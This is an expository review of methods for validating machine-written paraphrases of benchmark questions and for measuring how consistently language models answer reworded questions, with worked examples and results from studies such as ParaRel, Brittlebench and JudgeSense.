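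An edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues' experts accepted a rule that replaced "is" with "was" in film reviews, because "It was a really good show" is as positive as "It is a really good show". The same edit could change the answer to a question about who is president. Conversely, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

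### Overlap filters

The easiest check to run counts shared words, and researchers use it to set either a minimum or a maximum overlap. Iyyer and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.5 in short word sequences, to remove sentences that had strayed too far from the original. Faghih and colleagues wanted to remove near-copies, which would hardly test the model, so they divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and kept only rewordings that scored below 0.8.

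A minimum on shared words doesn't exclude the reversed flight, since "flights from Florida to New York" has all the words of "flights from New York to Florida". A maximum excludes the reversed flight, but also some good paraphrases. "Flights to Florida from NYC" shares four of its five words with the original, an overlap of exactly 0.8, so Faghih and colleagues' rule would reject it too. Neither limit measures meaning, and a rewording with few shared words can easily mean something else.

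### Embedding similarity

Many researchers therefore compare sentence embeddings and keep pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold. The ParaNMT score, for example, averages the word embeddings in each sentence and compares the two averages. An average does not depend on word order, so the two phrases describing opposite flights get a similarity of exactly 1, while the real paraphrase, which uses "NYC", gets a lower score.

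Deng's tests on PAWS-X showed that newer embedding models are only weakly sensitive to word order. The ParaFusion evaluation shows that their scores depend strongly on shared wording. PAWS pairs, which are near-copies whether or not they are paraphrases, had average similarities between 97% and 99.9% on eight embedding models. ChatGPT's much freer rewordings of PAWS sentences scored lower on all eight.

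Similarity scores can also miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about a grant programme, one saying that extra funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the original pair also accepts the negated one.

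Embedding similarity is better at catching paraphrases that change the topic than those that reverse a relation, drop a "not" or change a number. In a test question, these small changes are the most likely to alter the answer.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model can check whether each sentence follows from the other, which matches the strict definition of a paraphrase. Two sentences about flights in opposite directions should fail this check, since neither implies the other. Faghih and colleagues required an entailment score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

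Entailment needs to be checked in both directions because each catches a different error. The original doesn't entail a paraphrase that adds a detail, and a paraphrase that omits a detail doesn't entail the original. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) looked only for the first kind of error, defining an intrinsic hallucination as an output that the source does not entail. If the source describes the weather as cold and wet, a paraphrase that calls it cold and windy is a hallucination, but one that only calls it cold is not. A paraphrase of a mathematics problem could therefore pass a check based on this definition even if it omitted a number needed to solve the problem.

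Some researchers only check that the sentences do not contradict each other, which is a weaker requirement than entailment. "My dog is sick" does not contradict "My chihuahua is sick", so such a pair could pass even though the second sentence contains more information. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, checked for contradictions in both directions, required an embedding similarity of at least 0.7, and had native speakers of four languages examine samples.

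The entailment model can also be wrong. Faghih and colleagues used a network trained on MNLI, the same collection from which BERT learned to rely on word overlap. Their network is different and may do better, but it could have learned to do the same. Such collections also consist mostly of statements. A question is neither true nor false, so it is less clear what it means for one question to entail another.

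### Language models as judges

Researchers can tailor an LLM judge's instructions to the test, for example by telling it to check whether two questions ask for exactly the same information. Gogoulou and colleagues compared such judges with an entailment model. Each English item had a source sentence and two possible paraphrases, one of which contained a hallucination. Most of the errors were introduced deliberately, for example by changing a name, number, date or tense, adding "not", or replacing a word with its opposite. The entailment model reached an F1 score of 0.90. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.86 over six versions of the prompt, and Llama 3 8B averaged 0.51.

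The judges were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The larger Llama scored 0.94 when the prompt asked which paraphrase "supports" the source and 0.69 when it asked for a "hallucination" without defining the word. The smaller one scored 0.87 and 0.35. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better. But the task was easier than real filtering, because the judge only had to choose between two paraphrases, exactly one of which was bad.

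LLM judges can accept rewordings that are technically faithful but hard to follow. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests programs that pick out part of an image from a written description, reports that LLM judges often accepted very long or abstract rewordings, some close to riddles. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, accepted only the top score of 5, and added a filter to remove rewordings whose embeddings were too far from the original's.

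Faghih and colleagues required each rewording to pass both an entailment check and a judge. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written the rewordings. If it misread a question when rewording it, it could repeat the mistake when judging, and only the entailment model could then detect the error. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. If the disagreements were all errors in the rewordings, 2–8% of the rewordings had still changed the meaning.

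### Human raters and the synonym attacks

Human judgment is the standard for all these checks, but raters' scores depend on the question they are asked. Morris and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were. Raters could give two sentences a high score even when a one-word difference changed the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4.

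They used this question to re-examine two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words in a text with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer, and their inventors had reported very high success rates. Raters gave TextFooler's rewordings an average score of 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, so on average they did not agree that either attack kept the meaning. In one film review, TextFooler had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the new wording negative.

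According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's rewordings and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the original text. People shown a mix of original and altered sentences could tell which were which 69% of the time.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They used human ratings to help choose the thresholds and kept the search method the same. All the attacks in the table are on BERT.

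| Texts | Meaning preserved (1–5), original attack | Meaning preserved, strict attack | Success, original attack | Success, strict attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI entailment pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

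Most of the reported success therefore depended on replacements that the stricter checks rejected. But requiring a word similarity of at least 0.9 excludes many real synonyms along with bad replacements, so the low figures leave out some of BERT's valid failures. The strict attack still found clear errors, such as a review that BERT judged negative when it began "Skip the film" and positive when it began "Skip the films".

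The experiment also shows that sentence embeddings gave little protection. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on word similarity, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%, although every altered sentence still had a similarity of at least 0.98 to its original. Removing only the limit on sentence similarity raised the success rate to between 23% and 45%.

Loose checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's inventors had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the advantage came from accepting worse synonyms. When both attacks used the same checks, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

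Bad rewordings also made poor training data. Adding 7,382 of TextFooler's examples to the film-review sentences lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences, while adding 825 examples from the strict version did not. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

### How much could drift explain?

Suppose that a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly and 75% of the reworded ones, and that 5% of the rewordings changed the right answer. Suppose also that the model does just as well as before on the 95% of rewordings that are valid. Its measured accuracy is then

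0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × r

where r is the share of changed questions on which the model's answer still happens to match the old key. If r is 0, the accuracy is 76%, so drift accounts for 4 of the 5 points and leaves 1 point for real sensitivity to wording. On a multiple-choice test with four options, r might be nearer 0.25. The accuracy is then 77.25%, and drift explains 2.75 points.

In general, the drop due to drift is

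d × (a − r)

where d is the share of rewordings that changed the answer and a is the model's accuracy on the original versions of those questions. If the generator happened to spoil only questions that the model had answered correctly, a would be 1, and drift could explain all 5 points. It can never explain more than 5, so a drop of 15 points would be safe from this objection. A drop of 2 or 3 points would not be.

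Drift distorts results more when one bad rewording is enough to count a question as broken. With ten rewordings per question and a 5% chance of drift in each, about 40% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) have at least one rewording with a different answer. For a model with 80% accuracy, up to 32% of all questions could count as broken even if valid rewordings never changed its answers. Drift tends to cluster in difficult sentences, which would lower both figures.

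A search for rewordings that change the model's answer also picks out those whose meaning has changed, because they are the most likely to change the answer. Suppose that, of 1,000 rewordings of questions the model answered correctly, 950 are valid and 50 have a new right answer. If the model fails on 5% of the valid ones and the original answer key marks it wrong on all 50 of the others, there are about 48 real failures and 50 false ones. Only about half of the apparent failures then come from valid rewordings, even though 95% of all the rewordings are valid. Detecting this requires human raters to check the rewordings that broke the model, as they did for Iyyer and colleagues, and not just a random sample of the generator's output.

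## How is robustness to rewording measured?

After researchers check their rewordings, they have to summarize thousands of answers in a few numbers. The same answers can make a model look perfectly stable or very unreliable, depending on which numbers they choose.

The invented example below has ten questions, each in its original wording and four valid rewordings. A is always the right answer, and B and C are two different wrong answers.

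| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (each) | A | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | B | A | A |
| 6 | A | B | A | A | C |
| 7 | A | B | A | B | A |
| 8 | B | A | A | B | A |
| 9 | B | A | C | A | B |
| 10 | B | B | B | B | B |
| Number right | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The model gets seven questions right in every wording, but never the same seven.

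### Accuracy drop and flips

The simplest measure compares two scores:

accuracy drop = accuracy on the original wording − average accuracy on the rewordings

The accuracy drop here is 70% − 70% = 0. It shows whether the test as a whole would have given a different score if its writers had chosen other words. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, which shows how widely the scores spread and is also 0 here.

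Some studies measure how far a model's score drops on the worst rewording instead of the average one. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters the questions of existing benchmarks in several ways and reports the largest drop within each group of changes. One group contains six kinds of word-level change, such as typos, and another contains three kinds of paraphrase. The larger group has more chances to produce a low score, so part of any difference between the groups may come from their size.

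The flip rate counts individual changes:

flip rate = answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right ÷ all answers to rewordings

In the example, 10 of the 40 answers to rewordings differ in correctness from the answer to the original, a flip rate of 25%. Five go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so they cancel out in the accuracy drop. The flip rate shows how often a user who rewords a question would change whether the answer is right.

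Faghih and colleagues count changes per question. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across wordings. Here that is only question 8, or 10%. They also report the share of questions with at least two different results, here 50% (questions 5 to 9). Anyone comparing studies of "instability" therefore needs to know whether each study's figure is calculated like the 10%, the 25% or the 50%.

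Many studies reword only the questions a model originally answered correctly. In the example, the model gets 23 of the 28 rewordings of those seven questions right, so its accuracy seems to fall from 100% to 82%. This figure cannot rise, because it leaves out the gains on questions 8 and 9. It measures how dependable the model's right answers are, not whether rewording makes the model worse overall.

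### Consistency, strict accuracy and the worst wording

Consistency compares the answers with each other and ignores the answer key:

consistency = pairs of wordings that get the same answer ÷ all pairs of wordings

A question with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wordings, so five wordings give 10 pairs. On question 6 the answers are A, B, A, A and C, so three pairs agree. On question 10 all ten pairs agree, although the answer is wrong every time. Across the ten questions, 69 of 100 pairs agree, so consistency is 69%. If researchers compared only whether answers were right or wrong, they would count B and C as agreeing because both are wrong, and consistency would be 72%.

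Two other measures combine consistency with correctness:

strict accuracy = questions answered correctly in every wording ÷ all questions

any accuracy = questions answered correctly in at least one wording ÷ all questions

The model's strict accuracy is 40% and its any accuracy is 90%. Strict accuracy measures how often a user could rely on the model regardless of phrasing, and any accuracy measures how often the model can be right if someone finds a suitable phrasing.

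Worst-wording accuracy has two meanings. If researchers reword an instruction and use each version for the whole test, they can report the model's accuracy with the worst version, which is 70% in the example. But if they reword each question separately, the rewordings of one question don't correspond to those of another. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes each question's lowest score across eleven wordings and averages these scores. When answers are marked either right or wrong, this average equals strict accuracy, which is 40% in the example.

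Cao and colleagues scored each answer by its estimated chance of beating GPT-4's. Llama 2 70B averaged 29.2% over all wordings and 9.4% on the lowest-scoring wording of each question. The researchers treat the 9.4% as a lower bound on performance. Like the result of a search for failures, it does not measure how well the model performs in ordinary use.

Which measure to use depends on what the reader wants to know. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, point out that a company building a product can settle on one instruction, so it may care most about the score each model gets with the instruction that works best for it. The developer of a general-purpose model, whose users write their own instructions, has more reason to look at performance across many wordings.

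### ParaRel

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured consistency in its own right by testing whether BERT and similar networks give the same fact when a prompt is reworded. A network that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" with NBC, for example, should not complete "Seinfeld premiered on ___" with ABC.

The ParaRel dataset contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Its creators started from an existing set with one pattern per relation, then added paraphrases from another dataset, from Wikipedia and from their own knowledge of English. Two other experts corrected the patterns. Graduate students then judged a sample, accepting 95.5% of the paraphrases and rejecting 98.3% of the deliberately mismatched pairs.

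Elazar and colleagues filled the patterns with subjects from a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They measured consistency only on the 31 relations with a single right answer, because a question such as which country borders Greece has several. The networks had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation, which made the task easier. The table gives accuracy on the original pattern, consistency across patterns, "strict" accuracy and "any" accuracy, each averaged over the 31 relations.

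| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Strict accuracy | Any accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the relation's most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| BERT, smaller version | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% | 63.0% |
| BERT, larger version | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| ALBERT (a relative of BERT), largest version | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% | 58.8% |

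The larger BERT gave the same answer to both patterns in only 61% of pairs, ranging from 92% for capital cities to 44% for ownership. Even when the two patterns shared vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense, the figure was 79%.

The first row shows that a program can be perfectly consistent by ignoring the question, for instance by naming the same city as everyone's birthplace. BERT was also sometimes consistent but wrong. In all three patterns shown by Elazar and colleagues, it named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger, although the correct answer, Yahoo, is in the product's name. The larger BERT gave the same answer to 48% of pairs of wordings on facts it got wrong in every wording, compared with 65% on facts it got right at least once.

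Training can also raise consistency while lowering accuracy. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT to make matching predictions for paraphrases of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. When this was its only training goal, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they also kept training it to fill in the correct words, consistency rose to 64.0% and accuracy to 47.4%, while strict accuracy rose from 27.3% to 33.2%.

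Later studies reused the measure. For example, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applies it to languages other than English, and *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) uses a revised ParaRel.

### The number of wordings

ParaRel has between 2 and 20 patterns per relation, so high strict accuracy is much harder to achieve on some relations than on others. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others, its expected strict accuracy over n wordings is 0.8ⁿ and its expected any accuracy is 1 − 0.2ⁿ.

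| Wordings | Strict accuracy | Any accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 26% | 99.99% |
| 11 | 9% | over 99.99% |

The model is the same in every row. At the other extreme, a model that gets 80% of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording scores 80% on both strict accuracy (all wordings right) and any accuracy (at least one right), however many wordings there are. Real models usually fall between this extreme and independent answers. With five wordings and 70% average accuracy, independent answers would give 17% strict and 99.8% any accuracy, compared with 40% and 90% in the worked example.

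Strict and any accuracy are therefore comparable only at equal numbers of wordings, even within one study. When Faghih and colleagues filtered their rewordings of a mathematics test more strictly, the average number per question fell from 8.4 to 4.4 under one filter and to 7.3 under another. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each wording correctly, going from eight wordings to four would by itself raise strict accuracy from 17% to 41%. Average accuracy and pairwise consistency do not depend on the number of wordings in this way.

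Researchers can correct for unequal numbers by calculating the result for a fixed number of randomly chosen wordings. If a model is right on c of a question's n wordings, the chance that it is right on all of k randomly chosen ones is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For two wordings, question 5 contributes 6/10, questions 6 to 8 contribute 3/10 each, and question 9 contributes 1/10. Together with the four questions that are always right, this gives a strict accuracy of 56%, compared with 40% for all five wordings.

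Faghih and colleagues interpret "any accuracy", the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording, as a sign of knowledge that the model has but does not always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to name the capital of France by chance, because it could name thousands of other cities. The argument is weaker when there are few plausible answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options and six wordings of each question, a program that guesses at random would get about 82% of the questions right at least once.

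### Splitting the variance

*Brittlebench* separates the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over all questions and wordings then has two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question across wordings

If a model is right on a share p of a question's wordings, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). This is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and is highest, at 0.25, if it is right half the time. In the worked example, the variance is 0.16 for question 5, 0.24 for each of questions 6 to 9 and 0 for the others, an average of 0.112. The variance between questions is the variance of the ten shares (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0), which is 0.098. The total variance is the sum of the two, 0.21.

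The brittleness score is the part within questions as a share of the whole:

brittleness = 0.112 / 0.21 = 53%

Slightly more than half of the variation in correctness occurs between wordings of the same question. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues divide the sum of the within-question variances by the sum of the total variances. They score a benchmark the same way, summing over models.

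The brittleness score is a share of total variance, so it can be high even when few answers change. For example, a model might answer 100 questions in five wordings each and make one mistake in 500 answers. Its total variance is only about 0.002, but 80% of that comes from differences between wordings of the one question it got both right and wrong, so its brittleness score is 80%. The much less reliable model in the worked example scores 53%. Romanou and colleagues therefore interpret a high score for a benchmark as a possible sign that models have nearly mastered it.

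### Repeating the same wording

All of these measures treat a changed answer as an effect of the wording. But language models often choose each word at random according to its probability, so they can give different answers to the same question. A model with an 80% chance of being right on each wording would give one right and one wrong answer to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs of wordings. It would do so just as often if researchers asked the original question twice. The drop from 80% to its 26% strict accuracy on six wordings would then come from chance alone.

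Researchers therefore need to repeat the identical wording as a baseline. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, do this for LLM judges. They give each judge an instruction twice without changes, then give it a reworded version, and calculate

effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical runs

Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V4 Flash rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, using two wordings of the same prompt. Given the identical prompt twice, Llama gave the same rating 97% of the time and DeepSeek 67%. When the wording changed, those rates fell to 64% and 62%. Rewording therefore lowered Llama's agreement by 33 points and DeepSeek's by only about 5, a drop that could have been chance. Without the repeated-prompt rates, the two models would look equally sensitive to wording.

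DeepSeek could still be sensitive to wording, because a judge whose ratings often change between identical runs has less agreement for rewording to reduce. A judge that picked ratings at random would agree with itself 20% of the time under any wording, so the calculated effect of rewording would be 0. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to interpret results when agreement between identical runs is below 90%, as it was for DeepSeek. Without this rule, the average loss on the coherence task falls from 18.1 to 15.8 points.

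Agreement can also be high by chance. A judge that answers "yes" at random 95% of the time agrees with itself on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa would be about 0 for this judge.

Uncertainty is estimated by resampling whole questions, because a judge's answers about the same question are related. In a worked example with 50 answers across ten questions, the standard error of the average accuracy is 6.5 points if the answers are treated as independent, and about 10 points if only the questions are.

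Many studies, including those by Faghih and colleagues and Hua and colleagues, try to avoid chance variation by using deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. This removes deliberate randomness, but the computers that run a model can still introduce small variations, so repeating a run is still useful. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, with the randomness setting of Claude Opus 4.5 at zero and GPT-5 doing minimal reasoning. Because they could not measure variation between runs, they describe the share of variance attributed to wording as an upper limit.

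Deterministic decoding can also make a small change look large. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the right one a probability of 51%. If a rewording lowers this to 49%, the model switches from always right to always wrong. Repeated random sampling would show a change of only two percentage points. And deterministic decoding doesn't correct for rewordings that change the meaning or for grading mistakes.

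### Rankings of models

Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of models stays the same when the questions are reworded. Suppose the model in the worked example is compared with three others, P, Q and R. On the original wording, P gets nine questions right, Q eight, our model seven and R five. On rewording 1, Q falls to six and the others keep their scores. Our model moves from third place to second even though its score hasn't changed.

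Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Two models each move by one place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings.

Kendall's τ counts pairs of models instead. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order under both wordings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Mizrahi and colleagues use a version that adjusts for ties.

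For many wordings at once, they use Kendall's W:

W = 12Σ(R − R̄)² / (m²(K³ − K))

R is the sum of a model's ranks over m wordings, and R̄ is the average of these sums. In the example, the sums are 2 for model P, 5 for model Q, 5 for our model and 8 for model R, so R̄ is 5 and W = 12 × 18 / (4 × 60) = 0.9. Unlike ρ and τ, W runs from 0 to 1, so a W of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.8 can describe the same two rankings. Hua and colleagues instead average ρ over every pair of their 12 wordings.

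Some studies count how often a ranking changes at all, which is a much stricter test. If two neighbours among six models swap places, this counts as a change, but the rank correlation ρ is still 0.94. Such swaps are common when models have nearly equal scores, since one or two questions can decide the order. Accuracy can also fall sharply while the correlation stays at 1, because the ranking stays the same if rewording lowers every model's score by ten points.

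## Do current language models answer a reworded question the same way?

Current language models mostly answer a reworded question the same way, but even models with steady average scores change their answers to some questions. Three large studies measured how often this happens, all using a language model to write the rewordings.

| Study | Models | Questions | Did people check a sample of rewordings? |
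|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | 34, released up to late 2024 | 52,966 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks | No, only planned |
| Faghih and colleagues | 13, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 (2025) | 2,781 questions with free-form answers from four benchmarks | Yes |
| Romanou and colleagues | 8, from 2024 and 2025 | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | Yes |

The newest of these models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so the results do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

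### How often the answer changes

Lunardi and colleagues took their questions from science exams, a reading test, a test of common sense and MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects. Every question had four options, always in the same order. For 70–85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, a model on average chose the same option for all six wordings. It chose three different options on 2–5% of questions and all four on less than 1%.

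These averages combine models of very different accuracy. The best, Mistral Large, answered 87% of the original questions correctly, while the worst did no better than guessing. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models they tended to be less consistent (−0.51).

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that weak models often repeat one answer regardless of the wording, but they could not explain why the models whose answers changed least were also wrong most often. The paper's accuracy figures suggest an explanation. Four of the weakest models (Falcon 7B, two versions of BLOOM and a small EuroLLM) have the same score as one another on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%. This would happen if all four always chose the same option number. They would then be perfectly consistent,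 but right only when the correct answer had that number.

Guessing is much harder when a model has to write its own answer, as in the study by Faghih and colleagues. Two of their benchmarks test factual knowledge. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The other two test mathematics, with school word problems in GSM8K and harder problems in MATH-500. Answers on the factual tests were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

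The table compares GPT-4.1 with a small Qwen 3 model. "Changed" is the mismatch rate, or how often the verdict on the original differs from the most common verdict. "Mixed" is the share of originals whose rewordings received at least two different verdicts.

| Test | GPT-4.1, original accuracy | Changed | Mixed | Qwen 3 1.7B, original accuracy | Changed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 13.9% | 29.7% | 1.1% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
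| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 3.1% | 15.1% | 83.1% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 80.7% | 11.9% | 21.5% |

The smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the highest rates of the 13 models, at 23% changed and nearly 48% mixed. GPT-4.1 was steadier, but its verdicts were still mixed on 30% of the SimpleQA questions.

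GPT-4.1's accuracy on that test hardly changes if the most common verdict across wordings replaces the verdict on the original wording: 4.3% of all questions go from correct to incorrect, and 4.4% go from incorrect to correct. The model answered 25% of the questions correctly in every wording and 49% in at least one.

Many of the changes on SimpleQA were between a wrong answer and no answer. The small Qwen model got 1.1% of the original questions right, and "correct" was the most common verdict on its answers to the rewordings for 0.6%, so at most 1.7% of the questions can have changed to or from "correct". On the other questions where the verdict changed, about 20% of the total, the model gave a wrong answer to the original and mostly declined to answer the rewordings, or the reverse. These changes matter to a user, who may believe the wrong answer, but they do not show that the model knew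 the right one.

### How far the average score falls

In most of Faghih and colleagues' comparisons, average accuracy changed by at most about 5 points. The largest drop was 7.3 points, for Qwen 3 1.7B on MATH-500. Some models improved on the factual tests, such as Qwen 3 4B, which gained 2.9 points on TruthfulQA.

On GSM8K, however, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. GPT-4.1, which originally scored 94%, lost 4.3 points, and the smallest Qwen 3 model, which originally scored 63%, lost 4.4. The drop could be this uniform because some of the rewordings changed the problem. When people checked a sample from GSM8K, they disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the pairs. If that many rewordings changed the right answer, a model with 94% accuracy could lose up to 7 points without being sensitive to wording.

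GPT-4.1's errors were also mostly isolated. Its most common answer across the wordings was right on 93.6% of the problems, almost the same as its original score.

Faghih and colleagues tested the effect of faulty rewordings by keeping only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. This raised agreement with the human checkers from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The share of problems with a changed verdict then fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It did not fall for weak models, staying at about 13% for GPT-3.5 and rising from 17.7% to 18.8% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The weak models' instability therefore seems real, while faulty rewordings may explain a third to a half of the changed verdicts in the two stronger models.

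Lunardi and colleagues also found that most models lost accuracy, though the size of the loss is less clear. They built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by choosing one of the six wordings at random for each question. They then compared each model's score on the original benchmark with the middle half of its scores on the mixed versions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models had original scores above that range, five had scores within it and one had a score below it.

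With about 14,000 questions, the random choices largely average out, so this test can detect a very small loss. If a quarter of the questions are unstable and each of those has a variance of 0.2 across wordings, the middle half of the scores spans only about a quarter of a percentage point. A model that lost 0.2 points would then count as having done worse.

The averages suggest that rewording the questions lowers accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. Across all models, accuracy was 54% on both the first and fifth paraphrases. On the original questions, it was 59% with benchmarks weighted equally and 55% with questions weighted equally.

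A loss of that size could come from meaning drift, and Lunardi and colleagues' evidence against drift is weak. Models gave more distinct answers as the number of wordings increased, and Lunardi and colleagues interpret the orderly increase as a sign that the paraphrases were sound. But an extra wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so faulty paraphrases would also produce an increase. The equal scores on the first and fifth paraphrases show only that neither was harder than the other.

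Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword each question in three ways: by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or paraphrasing freely. They had people rate a sample of the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The table gives each model's average accuracy over six benchmarks. The last column shows its accuracy under the most harmful of six word-level changes, which included typos, missing small words and stray spaces.

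| Model | Original | New vocabulary | New structure | Free rewording | Worst word-level change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.3% | 78.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 78.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 74.5% | 75.7% | 66.4% |
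| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 65.6% | 65.5% | 65.8% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 34.1% |

Even the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points. It lowered GPT-5's score by 5.66 points, but this is an average over just six benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 12.35. Putting spaces around the punctuation marks, which changes no words, also lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points. One possible reason is that GPT-5 had partly memorised the original text of the questions. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so a user who lets it reason for longer may see better results.

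Word-level noise lowered every model's score more than paraphrasing did. Claude lost 6.5 points when the researchers inserted runs of spaces at random, and GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typos. The program gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, so the comparison was between careful paraphrases and text with far more typos than most people make.

The two Llama 3.1 models did better on paraphrased questions than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make questions easier by rewording them in more standard language, or that models may do better on text written by other models. But when the prompt included solved examples, the larger Llama 3.1 scored 3.3 to 4.3 points lower on the paraphrases instead of about 2 points higher.

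Machine-written paraphrases can make models look more sensitive to wording than they are if the meaning drifts, or less sensitive if the rewrite tidies up the question. Each effect is a few points, about as large as the average drops in these studies, so the averages alone are poor evidence of how much wording matters. Changes on individual questions, such as those on SimpleQA, are better evidence when they are frequent and go in both directions.

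### Do the rankings hold?

Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording largely preserved the ranking of the models they tested, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is compatible with the report by Romanou and colleagues that a single change to the questions altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

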